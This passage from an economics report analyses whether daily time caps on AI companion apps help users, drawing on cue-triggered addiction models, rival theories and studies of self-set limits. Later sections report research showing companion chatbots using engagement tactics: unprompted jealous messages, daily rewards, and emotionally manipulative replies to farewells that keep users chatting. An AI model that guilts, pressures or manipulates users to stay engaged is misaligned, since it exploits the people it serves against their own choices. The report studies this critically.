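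Most of the gain comes from the first reductions, because today's payoff is nearly flat close to its peak. Going from five hours to three yields about 93 percent of the improvement in that payoff that a cap at the myopic optimum would yield. A lapse slightly over the best amount does little damage, so whoever sets the cap doesn't have to locate the peak precisely.

This helps with the widow who deliberately spends three hours with her app every evening. If past use harms her at all, her myopic optimum is at least three hours, because concern for the future only reduces the time she chooses to spend. A cap must be at least that high to be certain not to hurt her. The person in the table would lose little by sharing a three-hour cap with the widow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a cap of two and a quarter hours would leave the widow no worse off.

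Gao restricts the theorem to addictive states that a person could have reached under the cap. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, state 25 qualifies only if the cap is at least 5 units, so the last row of the table falls just outside. When a new law takes effect, many heavy users would also be in excluded states, because they built up their habits before the cap existed. But no step of the proof uses the restriction, so the result also holds for them if payoffs and trigger probabilities follow the same pattern in the higher states.

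The example is an illustration, not an estimate. Gao tried several values for the trigger probability and chose functions that gave clear graphs. When the probability was too low, the simulated person always used, and when it was too high, they always chose rehabilitation. The paper doesn't report the discount factor or the payoff from rehabilitation, so readers can check the daily payoffs but can't reproduce the lifetime values.

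### Why the best cap is usually a little lower

The theorem covers caps at or above the myopic optimum. The myopic optimum isn't necessarily the best cap, and it usually isn't for someone in whom cues sometimes trigger compulsive use.

Suppose each extra half-hour today causes later harm worth $k$ in today's terms, and treat $k$ as a fixed number. The full value of using $q$ is then

$$9q-q^2-kq,$$

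which peaks at $q=(9-k)/2$. If $k$ is 1, the best amount is 4 units, or two hours, with a full value of 16. A deliberate user stops there without a cap. On a triggered day the same person uses the whole cap, so a cap of 4 makes the lapse no worse than a chosen day. A cap at the myopic optimum of 4.5 gives 15.75 on a triggered day, which is slightly worse.

The same result holds for any smooth payoff. At the peak of today's payoff, cutting a few minutes of use barely reduces that payoff, while the later harm falls in proportion to the minutes cut. The deliberate user already stops below the peak, so a cap set just under it doesn't affect them. The benefit disappears if cues never trigger the person or if use does no later harm.

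The gap between the myopic optimum and the best cap depends on the harm. In Gao's example, the direct harm is mild. One extra unit of addictive state causes about 0.06 in harm a day and fades quickly enough that the total harm is about five days' worth, so $k$ is about 0.3 if the person barely discounts the future. The best cap is then only four or five minutes below the myopic optimum. If $k$ were 3, the best cap would be an hour and a half.

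Setting the cap too low does more harm than setting it too high by the same amount. When $k$ is 1, a cap of 4.5 units loses 0.25 compared with the best cap, but only on triggered days, which are a third of days for the person in the table. A cap of 3.5 units loses 0.25 every day, because it also cuts into deliberate use. A thirty-minute cap would leave this person with a full value of 7 a day instead of 16.

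A cap below the myopic optimum may help or harm, and the theorem doesn't determine which. That depends on how often cues trigger the person, how much lasting harm the use does, and whether the person has good reason to talk for longer on some days. A legislator would need estimates of all three to defend a cap in that range. To defend a cap at or above the myopic optimum, a legislator would need to know only that cues sometimes trigger use and that use does some lasting harm.

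### When a cap leads people to use more

A cap may also change what people choose when they are thinking clearly. In Gao's Proposition 2, tightening a cap that is above the myopic optimum leaves deliberate use the same or raises it, provided that tightening reduces the harm from each additional unit of addictive state. Someone who knows that a lapse will be short has less reason to limit their deliberate use.

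The proposition is about the harm from one more unit of use, which can change differently from the total harm of being addicted. A looser cap makes life worse in every addictive state, but that alone gives a person no reason to use less today, since the damage is there whatever they do. They use less only if a looser cap increases the harm of moving from one state to the next.

In the worked example, moving from state 25 to state 26 raises the chance of a trigger by about two thirds of a percentage point. Under a cap of 10, a triggered day is worth 30.25 less than the best untriggered day, so the extra risk lowers the expected daily payoff by about 0.20. Under a cap of 8, the gap is only 12.25 and the reduction is 0.08. Adding the direct loss of 0.06 and counting five days of harm makes $k$ about 1.3 under the looser cap and 0.7 under the tighter one. Tightening the cap therefore raises deliberate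 use from 3.85 units to 4.15, or by about nine minutes a day. This calculation is rough because it ignores some feedback between triggers and later states, but in the simulation deliberate use also rises in every addictive state as the cap falls from 10 to 9 to 8.

A cap may raise or lower total time on the app. For a person triggered one day in three, the shorter lapses outweigh the extra deliberate use, and average use falls from 5.9 units to 5.4. For someone triggered one day in ten, the same nine-minute change would slightly raise the average. Both people are better off by the model's standard, so a regulator who judged a cap only by average time on the app could wrongly conclude that it had failed.

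#### The last hurrah

With looser caps, however, as the cap falls from 15 to 11, the simulated person chooses exposure in more addictive states but uses less when they do. Gao attributes this to a "last hurrah", as when some drinkers drink freely one last time before they enter treatment.

At a cap of 15, a triggered day has a payoff of −90, and the person avoids that risk in the higher states by choosing rehabilitation. Just before they reach those states, they use close to the myopic optimum because they expect to be in rehabilitation tomorrow, where no cue can trigger use, so an extra unit today does less harm than usual. Someone who has decided to delete a companion app in the morning might talk to it for longer tonight for the same reason. When a tighter cap makes rehabilitation unnecessary in those states, this extra use beforehand also disappears, which would explain why the amount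 falls.

#### Giving up on abstaining

Proposition 3 states that there is always some cap above zero at which the person chooses exposure in every addictive state. If the cap were zero, exposure would involve no use and no risk, and would be more pleasant than paying for rehabilitation. If the cap is very small, the worst possible lapse is so minor that exposure is still more pleasant. The proof requires rehabilitation to be strictly worse than exposure without use, which the paper assumes but doesn't list as a condition. If abstaining were free and painless, the result could fail.

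Gao's example is a recovering alcoholic who stays away from bars for fear of losing control. If a law stops bartenders from serving drunk customers, he may start going again, trusting the bartender to stop him. Similarly, someone who deleted a companion app after a bad month might reinstall it once a cap limits use to two hours a day.

A return of this kind benefits the user if the cap is at or above the myopic optimum, because the theorem applies and they could still abstain. But the cap in Proposition 3 may be much lower. It could remove the reason to abstain by making the app almost useless, including for people who had been using it well.

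Gao suggests that sellers may also benefit, since limiting how much each customer can buy could attract enough cautious customers to raise total earnings, even though the heaviest customers buy less. This seems plausible for an app with a flat subscription, because someone who uses it for one hour a day pays the same fee as someone who uses it for five. Gao does not work out when the extra customers would make up for the lost use.

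### What companion apps would have to be like

The theorem supports a daily cap on companion apps only if six things are true of the apps and the people who use them:

1. Cues set off some of the use. If all use is deliberate, a cap can only remove options. Heavy use isn't proof of a trigger, even when it reaches the limit. Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, study a model in which people plan their addiction rationally and use must stay between a minimum and a maximum. The best plan, under mild conditions, switches between those two extremes, so a person using the maximum has chosen it.

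2. Past use does harm and makes people more sensitive to cues. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links heavier use to slightly lower well-being later, among people whose heavy use continued. If past use were instead a benefit, for example because the app became more helpful as it learned about the user, people might sensibly use it for longer than is best for today. A cap at the myopic optimum would then cut into deliberate use, and the proof would break down at its first step.

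3. There is an amount of use beyond which nobody gains anything more that day. It has to hold for every user the cap covers and in every addictive state. If people who are more attached to a companion also get more out of a long conversation, the safe cap has to be high enough for them. The more users differ, the higher the safe cap is and the less it does for everyone else.

4. Triggered use stops at the cap. Gao acknowledges that compulsive users may exceed a legal limit, as people do when they carry more cannabis than the law allows. A triggered user who reaches the limit on one app could open another. A cap above the myopic optimum would then achieve little, and a lower one could restrict deliberate use without preventing lapses. The model also assumes that triggered use always lasts until the cap. The man who talks to his app in bed stops after two and a half hours without one, so lowering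 a cap from five hours to three would do nothing for him.

5. The cues stay the same when the cap changes. A company could respond to a cap by sending more notifications, or fewer. Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, model free services that earn money from users' time and can make themselves more addictive at the expense of quality. A limit on total time can lead them to become less addictive, because hooking the user no longer brings extra hours. When several platforms compete, some addictiveness remains at any such limit, since each still wants a larger share of the hours. A separate limit for each platform, set at the right level, would remove that motive too, and California's two hours per operator resemble this more than a limit on total time. If companies did the opposite and sent more cues, the effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit in the worked example.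 With a cut from five hours to four, the trigger probability would have to rise from 33 percent to 82 percent before today's average payoff was lower than before. With a cut to three hours, even a trigger every day would leave it higher.

6. Each day has at most one trigger, and only the total amount matters. In reality a cue at breakfast might set off an hour of chat and another at bedtime a second hour. Under a two-hour cap, those two lapses would use up the whole allowance and leave no time for a conversation the person had planned for later that night. A three-hour cap would leave an hour for it, so the looser cap could be better even if nobody gains from more than two hours of well-chosen use. The model also gives an hour at midnight the same value as an hour in the afternoon, although the first may cost the user an hour of sleep.

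## Two rival views: change the cues, or let users set the limit

Bernheim and Rangel would mostly change the cues that lead to unwanted use, and they did not conclude from their model that governments should cap hours of use. Other economists would let users set the limit. Some of them regard heavy use as a considered choice, while others think people who struggle with self-control will choose a limit for themselves if someone offers them a good one.

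### Acting on the cues

In the cue-triggered model, the same person sometimes uses deliberately and sometimes by mistake, and an outsider can seldom tell which. A compulsory rule that stops the mistakes will also stop some use the person wants. Bernheim and Rangel therefore think people generally do better under policies that help them avoid mistakes but leave them free to choose.

One such policy is to remove cues. Limits on tobacco and alcohol advertising remove a cause of compulsive use that sellers created, and smoking areas spare people who are trying to quit the sight of others smoking. Governments can also require counter-cues, which prompt people to resist. When Bernheim and Rangel wrote in 2005, Brazil and Canada required a disturbing picture of the effects of smoking on every cigarette pack. A strong enough picture might prompt thoughts that help a smoker resist, even if the same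 facts in plain words would not. Both policies place very little burden on deliberate users.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest delaying supply by a day. If pharmacies filled orders for a drug only on the following day, nobody could get it without planning ahead, and recovering heroin users could decide while clear-headed when not to order. The equivalent for a companion app would be a setting that lets users choose today how long the app will run tomorrow.

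The simplest way to change the cues in companion apps is to switch off notifications. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, combines this with time limits. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026), children under 13 would need a family account, through which parents could turn off notifications and rewards for heavy use, and limit hours. The break reminders in California and China are counter-cues, but if Bernheim and Rangel are right about cigarette packs, plain notices have only a weak effect.

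The main advantage of a cue rule is that it takes nothing away from people like the widow, who would choose her three hours anyway. Bernheim and Rangel show in the proofs for their 2004 paper that removing every trigger makes a person strictly better off if, in their present state, cues could override their judgment and they would rather not plan to use.

#### Why a tax can backfire

Economists often recommend a "sin tax" on goods that people consume to excess. In the cue-triggered model, such a tax mostly reduces use that people want, and it makes their lapses more expensive. If a companion app had to charge $2 an hour, a user who is thinking clearly might talk for less time, but a triggered user would talk for just as long and pay the charge.

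A tax on an addictive drug also takes the most money from people unlucky enough to become addicted. Nobody knows when they first try a drug whether they will become addicted, and no insurer sells cover against it. Bernheim and Rangel think governments should reduce the financial burden on people who become addicted, for example by subsidising treatment, whereas a tax adds to it.

In their simulations, a one-dollar tax on a week's supply of either the heroin-like or the cigarette-like good made people worse off, and a one-dollar subsidy made them better off. The best subsidy was 11 percent of the price for the heroin-like good and 17 percent for the cigarette-like good. These results are preliminary and leave out harm to other people, which could justify a tax.

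The argument against taxes does not apply to caps, because a cap doesn't raise the price and it ends a triggered session that a higher price would not have ended. But a cap is compulsory, so Bernheim and Rangel's preference for leaving people free to choose counts against it, especially if the cap is low enough to cut into planned conversations.

### When a cue rule is worth more than a cap

Gao's value function contains both the trigger probability and the cap, so it can be used to compare the two policies. The average daily loss from triggers is

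$$L=P(s)\,D(Q),$$

where $P(s)$ is the chance of a trigger and $D(Q)$ is how much worse a triggered day is than a deliberate one, including its effect on later days. A cue rule lowers $P$, and a cap lowers $D$.

The loss is a product and each policy cuts a different factor, so the policy that cuts its factor by the larger proportion reduces the loss more. The table uses the person in state 25 from Gao's example, who has a one in three chance of a trigger each day, and counts only today's payoff.

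| Policy | Chance of a trigger | Loss on a triggered day | Average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour cap | 33% | 30.25 | 10.1 |
| Five-hour cap, and a cue rule that prevents a quarter of triggers | 25% | 30.25 | 7.6 |
| Five-hour cap, and a cue rule that prevents half of triggers | 17% | 30.25 | 5.0 |
| Four-hour cap | 33% | 12.25 | 4.1 |
| Three-hour cap | 33% | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Three-hour cap, and a cue rule that prevents half of triggers | 17% | 2.25 | 0.4 |

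Lowering the cap from five hours to four helps this person as much as preventing about 60 percent of triggers would. A cue rule would have to prevent 93 percent of triggers to match a three-hour cap. Halving the triggers adds very little benefit once a three-hour cap is in place.

The cap does so well here because in Gao's model every lapse runs to the limit. For someone whose lapses end sooner, such as the man in bed, a three-hour cap would do nothing, while a rule that prevented half of the lapses would halve the loss. A cue rule also works better than a cap when the harm comes from starting at all, as when ten minutes of chat at midnight leave someone too alert to sleep.

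However, a cue rule works only on cues that a company or government can control, while a cap works whatever the cue. The man's cue is lying in bed at 11 p.m., which switching off notifications would not change. If most triggers are moods and times of day, even a strict rule on notifications might prevent only a small share of lapses.

Like a tighter cap, a cue rule may lead people to use the app more when they are thinking clearly. The rule would make triggers rarer in the more addicted states, so people in less addicted states would have less reason to fear becoming more addicted.

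### Heavy use as a plan

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, set out the theory of rational addiction in 1988. In their model, past use makes present use more rewarding, and people account for this when deciding how much to use. Someone who becomes addicted has weighed the pleasure against the later drawbacks and decided the pleasure is worth it. Apart from these effects over time, Becker and Murphy treat addictive goods like any others.

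The theory fits some features of companion apps quite well. A companion that remembers a year of conversations may be better company than a new one, so the hours a user spends early on are partly an investment. Someone looking only at the number of hours could mistake this investment for a loss of control.

A cap makes no difference to such a person if they never reach it, and otherwise it can only hurt them, because they could already have stayed under the limit and preferred not to. Defenders of the theory add that danger alone does not justify a limit, since most societies let adults go rock climbing and hang-gliding. They accept government action when use harms other people or when users are misinformed, but they favor a tax that reflects the harm in the first case and better information in the second.

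The model also predicts that if a government announces in January that a cap will begin in July, heavy users will start to cut down before July, because they have less reason to keep building a habit that the cap will soon interrupt. Researchers have found that smokers do cut down when they expect cigarette prices to rise, which is among the best evidence for the theory.

Becker and Murphy's model has more trouble explaining people who restrain themselves. Bose and Makris (2010) point out in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption and the Value of Information* that a person in this model would never avoid cues or enter rehabilitation. Such a person also wouldn't pay for an app that blocks other apps, since anyone who wanted to use those apps less would do so without it.

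### Why people might want fewer options

#### Temptation

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who reject Bernheim and Rangel's talk of mistakes, have their own explanation of why people restrain themselves. In their model, it can be costly to have a tempting option available even for someone who resists it. They value a set of options $A$ as

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\,[u(x)+v(x)]-\max_{y\in A}\,v(y).$$

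Here $u$ is how good an option is apart from temptation, and $v$ is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest $u + v$. Self-control lowers their utility by the difference between the highest $v$ available and the $v$ of the option they picked.

Suppose the man in bed can sleep ($u=10$, $v=0$), chat for half an hour ($u=7$, $v=2$) or chat for hours ($u=4$, $v=5$). He sleeps, because that has the highest total ($u+v=10$), but resisting the long chat lowers the evening's value from 10 to 5. With a half-hour cap he still sleeps, but he has to resist only the short chat, which lowers the value to 8. The cap helps him even though he doesn't use the app in either case.

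In the addiction version, past use makes resisting harder. If both temptations doubled, the user would chat for hours without the cap, which is worth 4, and for half an hour with it, which is worth 7. Leaving the phone in another room would be worth 10 in every case.

Bose and Makris report that bans help in this model, while taxes do harm unless use hurts other people. A tax makes the long chat more expensive but leaves it available. A compulsory cap removes it, so it would help people who are tempted. But these people know they are tempted and would set a limit themselves, so a cap gives them little that a reliable self-set limit would not. It also takes options away from people who aren't tempted.

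Gao's main objection to the model is that it isn't clear whether the satisfaction of giving in and chatting for hours should count as part of someone's well-being.

#### Present bias

Another explanation is present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. The economist David Laibson wrote an influential model of it in the 1990s, and Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi later applied it to addiction. Suppose the man in bed values an extra hour of chat on Tuesday night at 6, and the tiredness it causes on Wednesday is a loss of 8. On Monday, both are in the future, so he weighs them equally and wants to skip the hour. By Tuesday night, he gives everything that comes later only 70 percent of its weight, so the tiredness counts as a loss of 5.6 and he stays up. If he knew this on Monday, he would pay something for a lock on the app.

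Unlike a triggered user, he still weighs costs on Tuesday night, so he might go to sleep if the extra hour cost $2. For this reason, Gruber and Kőszegi recommend high taxes on addictive goods, whereas Bernheim and Rangel think such taxes can do harm.

In the present-bias model, the effect of a compulsory cap depends partly on whether people know about their bias. Those who do can set their own limit, so a cap adds little for them. The people who gain most from a cap do not expect to overuse, so they would not set a limit themselves. Laibson (2018) writes in lecture slides that such naive people prefer freedom and would never bind themselves without compensation. A cap harms people without this bias who want long sessions.

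#### When a craving is a real want

Bose and Makris's model supports a cue rule but not a cap. It treats a craving as a real change in what a person wants. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evening is worth 10 to a person with no craving, 6 if they have a craving and satisfy it, and 3 if they have one and can't satisfy it. The person would pay to avoid the craving. Once it comes, though, they are better off using the app, provided they have taken into account that using it makes future cravings more likely. Preventing the craving raises the value of the evening from 6 to 10, while a cap that blocks the app lowers it to 3.

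In this model, users act on the information they have but may not know how addictive a product is for them. Bose and Makris therefore recommend campaigns that tell people how addictive it is, not only how harmful.

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone's craving is a real want or has overridden what they want, because they use the app either way. What they say the next morning may be better evidence. They would presumably be glad of a cap that had saved them from a mistake, but would remember a miserable evening if it had left them with an unsatisfied craving.

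### An experiment with self-set limits

The best evidence on whether people want to limit their own future use comes from a study of social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads in spring 2020. The ads did not mention phone use, to avoid attracting mainly people who were worried about it. About 2,050 people started the experiment, and 1,938 finished it.

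Participants installed an app that checked every five seconds which program was on the screen. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and counted them all as social media. They then tested two ways of reducing use. They randomly assigned each one separately, so a participant could get one, both or neither.

| | Bonus for using less | Self-set limits |
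|---|---|---|
| Who received it | 25% of participants | 60% of participants |
| How it worked | $50 for each hour cut from average daily use over three weeks, up to $150 | A daily limit for each app, chosen by the user, with any change taking effect the next day |
| Fall in use | 56 minutes a day (39%) while the bonus ran | 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks |
| Change in a well-being index | Up 0.09 standard deviations | Up 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance |

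The one-day wait for changes to a limit works like Bernheim and Rangel's next-day orders, because a person can't loosen today's limit in the middle of a session. When an app reached its limit and shut, some users could extend the limit at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Setting a limit was optional, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. On average, people with access to the limits would give up $4.20 to keep them for another three weeks.

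The bonus was a way to test for habit, and it showed that using less for a while made it easier to continue. People who had received the payments still used 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

The rational addiction model did badly in one direct test, in which researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it started. Someone who plans for their habits should have begun to cut down at once, because a weaker habit would make the bonus easier to earn. Participants' response was 12 percent of what the model predicted for such a person, and may have been zero. They correctly forecast that the bonus would have lasting effects on their use, but did not act on that knowledge.

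#### How much use they attributed to poor self-control

To estimate how much people overuse, the researchers built a model with two main parts, habit and temptation. Habit grows with use and makes further use more attractive. Temptation is a number $\gamma$. When planning ahead, people value $x$ minutes of use at $u(x)$, but in the moment they act as if it were worth $u(x)+\gamma x$. If $\gamma$ is zero and people pay full attention to their habits, the model becomes Becker and Murphy's.

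The researchers assumed self-set limits removed all temptation. Limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, so temptation directly caused at least that much. But each extra minute also strengthens the habit, which increases later use. Including that effect in their model, the researchers attribute 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of all use, to poor self-control. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, the true figure is higher.

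These participants were not a representative sample, and the pandemic had increased their screen time. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have done less. None of the apps was a companion app, so the 31 percent figure can't be applied to companion apps. But the experiment does show many adults will restrict a digital habit when someone makes it easy.

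The results are harder to interpret under the cue-triggered model, in which price should have little effect on compulsive use. An incentive worth about $2.50 an hour cut use by 39 percent. Cues may trigger only part of the use, or people may have responded in advance by leaving the phone in another room, which the model allows. The researchers measured minutes of use but not how each session began, so their data can't show whether either explanation is right.

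#### What later work adds

Individual participants differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in their policy brief *Digital addiction* that poor self-control accounts for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. They conclude that tools that let people choose their own level of support may suit this problem better than uniform rules. The figures on the bonus imply that participants without it used these apps for about two hours and 24 minutes a day. A two-hour cap would therefore have restricted the average participant, but could not have distinguished those who wanted to cut down from those who were content.

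Another question in the brief is how firm a self-set limit should be. A limit that people can override at once, as they can with most tools built into phones, may do little, but if they can never override it, they may regret setting it and give up on the tool. A short delay before an override takes effect could solve this if temptation fades quickly, because people would be less tempted by a chat ten minutes from now than by one right away. Allcott and colleagues are studying this with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer, using the different delays in the original experiment.

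Self-set limits can also go wrong. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people who only partly understand their own self-control problems often choose the wrong kind of commitment, which can harm them. For example, someone might agree to pay a penalty for staying up past a limit on the app, then break the limit anyway and lose both sleep and money.

Some people may fail to set limits because they are too optimistic about their time. Experiments in *Why Do We Procrastinate?* (2020) suggest that people fail to follow their plans partly because they underestimate future demands on their time, not only because of present bias. Telling people about their own past choices might then help. Allcott and colleagues reminded participants of their recent use before asking for forecasts, and the group with neither treatment still underestimated its use by about 6 minutes a day. This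 was only 4 percent of their use, so most of these adults were not very naive about it.

### The case against a limit for everyone

Alex Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), Ambrose calls government-set time caps "a blunt mandate that undermines parental authority". Ambrose argues that what harms one child may be valuable for another, and that parents know their child's maturity and needs better than legislators do. Ambrose therefore wants companies to give parents simple controls over time, privacy, flattery and rewards.

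Ambrose also argues that time caps rest on a mistaken idea of addiction. Alcohol and tobacco harm every child who uses them because every brand contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ widely and research has not shown that they cause harm on a similar scale. Some young people turn to them for support when no adult is available. A legal cap would also require companies to check ages, and it would probably face a free-speech challenge under the U.S. First Amendment. Children could evade the cap by opening more accounts.

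These are good reasons not to treat a chatbot like a cigarette. But the argument for a cap requires only that cue-triggered use cause some lasting harm, even if it is less than the harm from smoking. Ambrose accepts something close to this for certain features, such as a reward that unlocks only after a set time in conversation, which may lead a child to give up sleep.

Elsewhere, Ambrose infers what is good for users from what they choose. For example, people prefer flattering chatbots even when the advice is bad, and Ambrose takes this as a reason not to ban flattery. Anyone who thinks some use is a mistake will not accept that inference without more evidence.

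#### Who will set the limit?

Self-set limits and parental controls work only if someone sets them. Allcott and colleagues point out that most large platforms and devices already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in menus. In their experiment, they used surveys to guide people through setting limits, and 89 percent used the feature.

Minors are a harder case for user-set limits. Allcott and colleagues note that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them, may form habits more easily, and may be less aware of their own self-control problems. They may therefore have little interest in limiting their use. Parents can set limits for them, but this helps least when the parents are too busy or too unfamiliar with the app to do so.

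A default limit avoids some of this difficulty because it applies unless someone changes it. In 2019, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a default of 30 minutes a day for social media. Parents can change California's two-hour default for minors, which addresses much of Ambrose's objection about parental authority, but not the one about age checks. Critics can still object that parental controls are too uniform if a law prescribes them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the CHATBOT Act a "one-size-fits-all mandate" on how families supervise teenagers.

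For adults, the model that Gao extends would support a firm cap over an adjustable default only if people would switch the default off when a cue has triggered the urge to use the app. Making them wait a day before any change takes effect would largely prevent that. The remaining case for a firm cap would then depend on people who would remove the limit while calm and later regret it.

### The facts in dispute

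These views lead to different policies partly because they assume different answers to questions that research could settle:

- **How much heavy use begins with a cue, and who controls the cue?** If notifications start most unwanted sessions, a cue rule could prevent them. If loneliness or bedtime does, only a limit on use will help.
- **How long do unwanted sessions last?** A cap above their usual length has no effect on them. If they run on until something stops them, even a generous cap could do a great deal.
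- **Does a small cost or a short delay stop them?** If so, self-set limits with a delay may be enough, and present bias describes the problem better than a triggered state does.
- **How do people feel after the service has cut them off?** Relief the next morning would suggest that the cap had prevented a mistake, while continued distress would suggest that it had blocked something they really wanted.
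- **Do the people who overuse most know it?** Those who know can set their own limits. If the heaviest users don't expect to overuse, voluntary tools will miss the people who need them most.

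## Whether cues set off heavy use of companion apps

Gao's theorem supports a cap on companion apps only if cues trigger some of the use, and do so more often as past use builds up. Researchers have described these apps' cues in detail but know much less about how people respond to them.

### The cues in the products

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) audited five popular apps built to simulate a personal relationship: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a fixed script in each app, from creating an account to cancelling a paid subscription, and colleagues then reviewed the recordings for features that could work against the user. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what messages it would send.

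All five apps had default settings that used up the user's time or money or reduced their privacy, and at least one turned notifications on by default. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. Replika, Linky and Paradot rewarded the first visit each day. They also scored the user's relationship with a character in levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as more intimacy. Apps without a daily reward encouraged regular visits in other ways, for example by sending unprompted messages or expressing worry about a user who had been away.

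Interviews show what such messages can be like after months of use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman who visited her boyfriend's city got notifications from her companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else. Another said her companion sometimes wrote first, which she thought might partly be the platform nudging her to chat. When a student left for school, his companion asked him to tell it about his day that night after he finished studying, which tied the next session to a time of day.

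Not all of these features are cues in the model's sense.

| Feature | What it does | Is it a cue in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification or unprompted message | Brings the app to mind at a moment the company picks | Yes, once past use has tied it to the reward of chatting |
| Daily reward | Pays the user for opening the app | Not by itself, since someone thinking clearly might want the payment |
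| Relationship level | Gives the user progress to build on | Not by itself, for the same reason |
| Follow-up question or appeal at goodbye | Lengthens a session already under way | No, because the session has already started |
| Bedtime, boredom or loneliness | Prompts use without any message | Yes, and no company can switch it off |

Someone who opens Replika to collect coins may be acting deliberately. But a daily reward also gets people to open the app repeatedly in the same circumstances, such as over breakfast or in bed, and those circumstances can become cues themselves. If so, a rule against rewards and notifications would protect new users more than established ones, who already have the routine.

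The audit recorded how the apps work but not how people reacted to them. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and approached people who had posted about their relationships, so their interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

### When a user says goodbye

The most careful experiments on the design of these apps concern the end of a session. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent in two datasets from newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

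The researchers then tested six apps. A language model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Out of 200 replies from each app, they counted 118 that did so from PolyBuzz, 114 from Talkie, 62 from Replika, 53 from Character.ai, 27 from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31 percent.

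About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others described the companion as hurt or as physically holding the user back, demanded an answer, or hinted that the user would miss something.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but did not tell them in advance that they would.

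| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Wants to say one more thing first | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

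The paper's claim that such replies raise engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, an extra 82 seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other appeals, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent the participant answered politely, as if trying not to offend Jessie.

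The process in the cue-triggered model probably didn't cause this, even though it looks like wanting without liking. That process depends on a history of rewarding use, and these participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. Curiosity and politeness seem enough to explain the delay. The researchers had also told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have particularly wanted to leave.

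A triggered session in Gao's model runs until the cap ends it, whereas a farewell appeal only adds time for someone who has already decided to stop. If farewells occur in 12 to 23 percent of conversations and 37 percent of the replies to them are manipulative, between 4 and 9 percent of conversations include such an appeal. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different apps, and the share would be higher among long conversations. Users who have been attached to a companion for a year may also stay much longer after an appeal than people with no attachment to it. But if the usual delay is a minute or two, a two-hour cap would rarely shorten it. A rule against these appeals, which California and China have adopted in different forms, would remove the delay without limiting people who want to keep talking.

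### Sessions that start without a notification

Research on phones in general suggests that notifications start only a small share of sessions. For *Why are smartphones disruptive?*, Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021) had 37 people, all in their twenties, wear small cameras as they went about their lives, then interviewed them about the footage. The 200 hours of video contained 1,130 phone interactions. Users began 89 percent of these themselves, and alerts prompted the other 11 percent, according to a summary by the researchers' university, LSE (2020).

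A randomised trial reported in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) is consistent with this. The trial had 205 participants and tested the effect of turning off notifications for a week, while software logged phone use. Turning them off did not change how often people checked their phones or how long they spent on them. *Beyond the Buzz* concludes that notifications may not play a prominent role in driving phone use. Reducing interruptions could still have other benefits. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues report benefits from delivering notifications in batches, but better well-being does not show that people use their phones less.

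In Gao's example, a person with a five-hour cap loses an average of 10.1 units a day to triggers. If notifications also start 11 percent of triggered sessions on companion apps, preventing those sessions would reduce the loss to about 9.0, while lowering the cap to four hours would reduce it to 4.1. The true share could well be higher, because a message that appears to come from a jealous partner is harder to ignore than a weather alert. No trial has tested switching off only that kind of message. A one-week trial with people who have owned phones for years also can't show whether notifications helped form the habit.

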